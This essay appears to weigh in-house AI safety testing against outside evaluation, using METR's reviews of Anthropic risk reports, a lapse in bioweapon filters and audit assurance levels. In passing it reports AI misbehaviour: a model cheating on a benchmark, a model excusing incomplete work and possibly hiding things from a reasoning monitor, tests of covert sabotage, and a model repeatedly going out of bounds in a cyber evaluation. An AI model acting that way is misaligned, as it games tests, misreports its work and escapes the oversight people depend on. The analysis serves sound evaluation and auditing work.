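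These are good reasons to involve outsiders, but they aren't reasons for the developer to stop testing. Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did. Replacing in-house testers with evaluators who depend on the developer would make the results look more independent without making them more honest.

Even the strongest advocates of outside scrutiny assume that developers will keep testing their own models. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that verify a developer's claims, and a developer that ran no tests would have little basis for making any. Similarly, a company has to keep its own accounts for financial auditors to check.

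### The case for keeping in-house tests

A developer's staff know how they trained the model, what they changed last week and which results surprised them. Outsiders usually see only a few checkpoints. Anthropic says its programme aims to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Six METR employees with company laptops will narrow that gap, but they can't know everything Anthropic's staff collectively know.

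A developer also needs some results within hours or days, because training errors are easier to correct when caught early. Suppose training lasts 100 days and the staff test a new checkpoint every day. An outside team that takes three weeks over each assessment, as METR did with GPT-5, could complete four in that time. If a fault appeared just after the team received a checkpoint, the team would receive the next one three weeks later and take another three weeks to assess it, so the developer would train a faulty model for six weeks before learning of the fault. A permanent outside team could work faster, but to match daily in-house testing it would need far more people than the field can spare.

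The argument that outsiders lack the necessary equipment is weaker, because a developer can give them access to it, as OpenAI could have done with its retrained copy of gpt-oss.

Responsibility is a better reason to keep in-house tests. When an outside evaluator reports a fault, only the developer can retrain the model, add a filter or postpone the release. If outsiders did all the testing, a developer could release a model because they had approved it, then blame them for whatever they missed. The developer might also lose the staff who understand the results well enough to act on them.

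The developer's conflict of interest is also less severe in its internal testing than in what it publishes. John Strand, who owns a security firm, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a company's models going rogue "is an actual business risk". Managers who want to avoid that need accurate results, even if they would prefer to keep them private. This incentive gives less protection against harms that fall mainly on other people, such as a cyberattack a customer carries out with the model's help.

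Outside evaluators would also lose a source of evidence if developers stopped testing in-house. When cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol spoiled METR's measurement, METR relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports depended even more on Anthropic's own work.

### What METR found in Anthropic's sabotage report

In its risk reports, Anthropic presents arguments about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of these arguments. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Two 2026 reviews cover Claude Opus 4.6 and allow a detailed comparison of Anthropic's claims with an outside reviewer's assessment.

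The earlier of the two, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), examines the risk that the model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered eight ways this could happen, such as planting hidden flaws in code or corrupting the training data of future models, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

METR agreed with that conclusion, but had more doubts about the reasoning. Of the 15 claims it rated in the report, it agreed or mostly agreed with 14, but found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. Much of the other evidence on alignment depends on that claim, because a model that could hide its goals would also pass the tests.

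METR also pointed to some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and suspected that there was more. Anthropic had relied heavily on artificial scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR had noticed that the model's reasoning often made excuses for incomplete work, for example by calling a solution "directionally correct". Anthropic had said that, in the exceptions it knew of, the model had not actively tried to hide what it was doing from a monitor that could read its reasoning. METR thought the excuses might point to a tendency to hide things in this way.

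Private correspondence with Anthropic changed some of METR's judgements. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks and that staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. After receiving this and other information, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

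Anthropic also told METR about problems with its experiments on SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Opus 4.6 had probably done worse than Anthropic had reported. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to act covertly, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained unnoticed mistakes. The public report did not include what Anthropic had told METR in private.

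METR also checked Anthropic's redactions. It saw the five passages missing from the public version and thought that publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. However, it thought Anthropic could safely publish part of one passage. Ordinary readers can't judge this without seeing the passages, and they would have little reason to take the developer's word for it.

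The review came too late to influence the release of Opus 4.6, which had been on sale for weeks. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in public use without major incidents.

### Sixteen survey answers about automated research

METR's second review of 2026 covers a chapter of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The chapter considers whether Opus 4.6 could automate research and development, which might make AI advance too fast for people to manage its dangers. Anthropic called the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low.

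Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show the model's limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical option was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen it, so the survey could not show that the chance was very low.

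Five of the 16 employees initially gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them for clarification and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one and lists it among the significant problems in its original review. An accurate summary would have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly.

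METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard to change their minds, although METR saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic had followed up only with employees whose answers implied more risk, and the survey's title and introduction told respondents that the company would use it to decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. METR recommended neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

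METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any risky field of science. The review alone could show only that Anthropic had not proved its case, so METR needed the other evidence to judge whether the conclusion was right.

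METR did not test Anthropic's assumption that AI research would show signs of automation before other dangerous fields did, because it lacked the expertise. It also objected that ruling out full automation does not rule out the danger, since a model could greatly accelerate AI research while people still set the direction.

This review could not have affected the release either. METR began it on 6 March 2026, a month after the launch, and sent Anthropic the final versions on 27 April. Anthropic was expected to correct the miscount, so the review did improve the public record.

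The timing also shows why such a review can't easily replace a developer's pre-release tests. Part of METR's evidence existed only because the model was already public. METR says that without outside evidence, it would probably have requested much more information and might have classed some of the problems as critical. A developer that needed METR's approval before launch might have had to wait for better evidence. That would have been good for safety, but Anthropic would have had to do much of the work of producing that evidence.

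### An eleven-month gap in the biological safeguards

Outside evaluators can miss a serious problem when it lies in a part of the company they are not examining. METR did not review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, Anthropic disclosed a failure in that area, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and generated around 133 million exchanges.

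An outsider attacking the public product during those months would have encountered the filters and could have correctly reported that they worked, but the report would not have covered the platforms where the filters were off. To find the gap, the outsider would have needed a list of every route to the model and a record of which filters ran on each.

The episode only partly supports the case for in-house testing. Anthropic itself disclosed the problem, but it had left the filters off for 11 months, even though its staff could have checked the filters' coverage at any time.

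SecureBio, which is reviewing the August report's chapter on this subject, has relevant expertise, but it also helped develop several of the tests Anthropic used in its own assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. *SecureBio*, a page of notes on the evaluations of that model, lists these tests. In one, a model tries to design pieces of DNA that will get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order but can still be assembled into a dangerous virus.

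If the August chapter relies on the same tests, SecureBio is reviewing results from methods it helped create. It can still notice if Anthropic misreports a score or draws too strong a conclusion, but it is less likely to see a flaw in the test itself. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic, because Epoch AI lists SecureBio's virology test among the three benchmarks that developers use most often. Other biologists should review the design of the tests, while SecureBio checks how developers use them.

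A review of a published report comes too late to stop the release of models already on sale. SecureBio's tests of unreleased models, such as those it ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, are better suited to stopping a release.

### Faults that developers had already described

An outside test can also show the consequences of a fault the developer already knows about. In UK AISI's cyber evaluation of July 2026, for example, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly went out of bounds. Anthropic partly blamed two alignment problems for that summer's incidents, and says it had described both in earlier system cards.

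The institute's runs therefore showed how often one model broke the rules in a particular setting and how far it would go, but they did not reveal a new type of fault. Anthropic had already identified the problems, though it had not prevented the incidents. UK AISI allowed internet access although it had reason to expect trouble. Outside testers could use system cards as a list of known faults when they decide how to contain a model.

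Anthropic said it would analyse the incidents in depth and planned an independent review by METR. Anthropic's staff have the records and knowledge to explain what went wrong, and METR can check whether their explanation is too favourable to the company.

Very little outside evidence about Opus 4.6 was available before the launch, because UK AISI and Apollo Research had only days with the model. Anthropic's alignment assessment drew on some outside testing, but also on simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internals and monitoring of early use. METR later showed that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour, but without the assessment, Anthropic would have released the model with hardly any evidence about its alignment. This comparison reflects conditions in 2026 more than the potential of outside testing, since a law could give outsiders more time.

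Rival developers are the outsiders best equipped to replace in-house testers. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models in 2025, both had the staff and computers they needed, but a developer is unlikely to open its training records to a competitor. The models were already on sale, so the results could not change the decision to release them. Companies that regularly tested each other might also go easy on their rivals, hoping for the same in return. Tests by rivals are most useful for finding faults that can be detected through an API, such as the sycophancy that both companies found.

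### How much confidence an outside audit can give

The four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, called AALs, indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditors can establish | Status in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with heavy reliance on the company's information | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline |
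| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A wider range of systems, processes and risks, with fewer untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

METR's 2026 reviews seem closest to AAL-1, because METR worked largely from summaries and answers that Anthropic supplied. METR's embedded team at Anthropic should be able to meet more of the AAL-2 description. Neither arrangement would reliably expose a company determined to deceive its reviewers.

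Below AAL-4, outside evaluators still have to take a developer's word for some things, which may include how it trained the model or whether the version they tested is the one on sale. This limits the argument for replacing in-house testing, because people who distrust a developer want outside evaluation so that they don't have to take its word. At present, outside evaluation can reduce the need to trust a developer but can't remove it.

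An audit also goes out of date. According to the paper, each finding should state the assumptions behind it and lapse when they no longer hold. METR's verdict on automated research applies to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. It does not cover Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced before METR finished. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reports. The developer's staff have to assess new models during the months when no outside verdict covers them.

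The paper recommends that audits also cover risks that METR and SecureBio did not examine in these reviews, such as theft of models or user data, and social effects like addiction to AI. It proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work. Outside auditors would need this supervision even more if nobody else tested the models.

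### Which relation suits which claim

Developers have to look for a model's faults themselves, because they need results throughout training and have to act on them. But outsiders are much better suited to vouching for the model to the public. When a developer says publicly that a model is safe, readers should give more weight to evaluators who have seen the evidence than to the developer's assurance.

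None of the comparisons supports replacing in-house tests with outside evaluation for a whole type of claim, except in narrow subjects where the developer lacks the expertise or security clearance to test at all. Elsewhere, how outside evaluation should best relate to in-house testing depends on what the developer is claiming.

| Type of claim | Relation the evidence supports | What the developer still has to do | Main evidence |
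|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: "The model cannot automate research" | Addition, plus replication of results close to a threshold | Test new checkpoints throughout training | METR's own tests helped to support a conclusion that Anthropic's staff survey could not |
| Safeguards: "Our filters block dangerous requests" | Addition, through attacks on the filters, plus a review of where they run | Check that the filters cover every route to the model | Attacks on the public product could not have revealed the gap on the feedback platforms |
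| Alignment: "We found no dangerous hidden goals" | Review and addition together, plus replication of any experiment that is central to the argument | Test behaviour and internals throughout training | METR pointed to misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, but needed Anthropic's information about training |
| Company practice: "We monitor our internal agents" | Review by embedded evaluators, plus addition through attacks on the monitoring | Monitor continuously and fix what evaluators find | Outsiders working with internal systems found new weaknesses in monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI |
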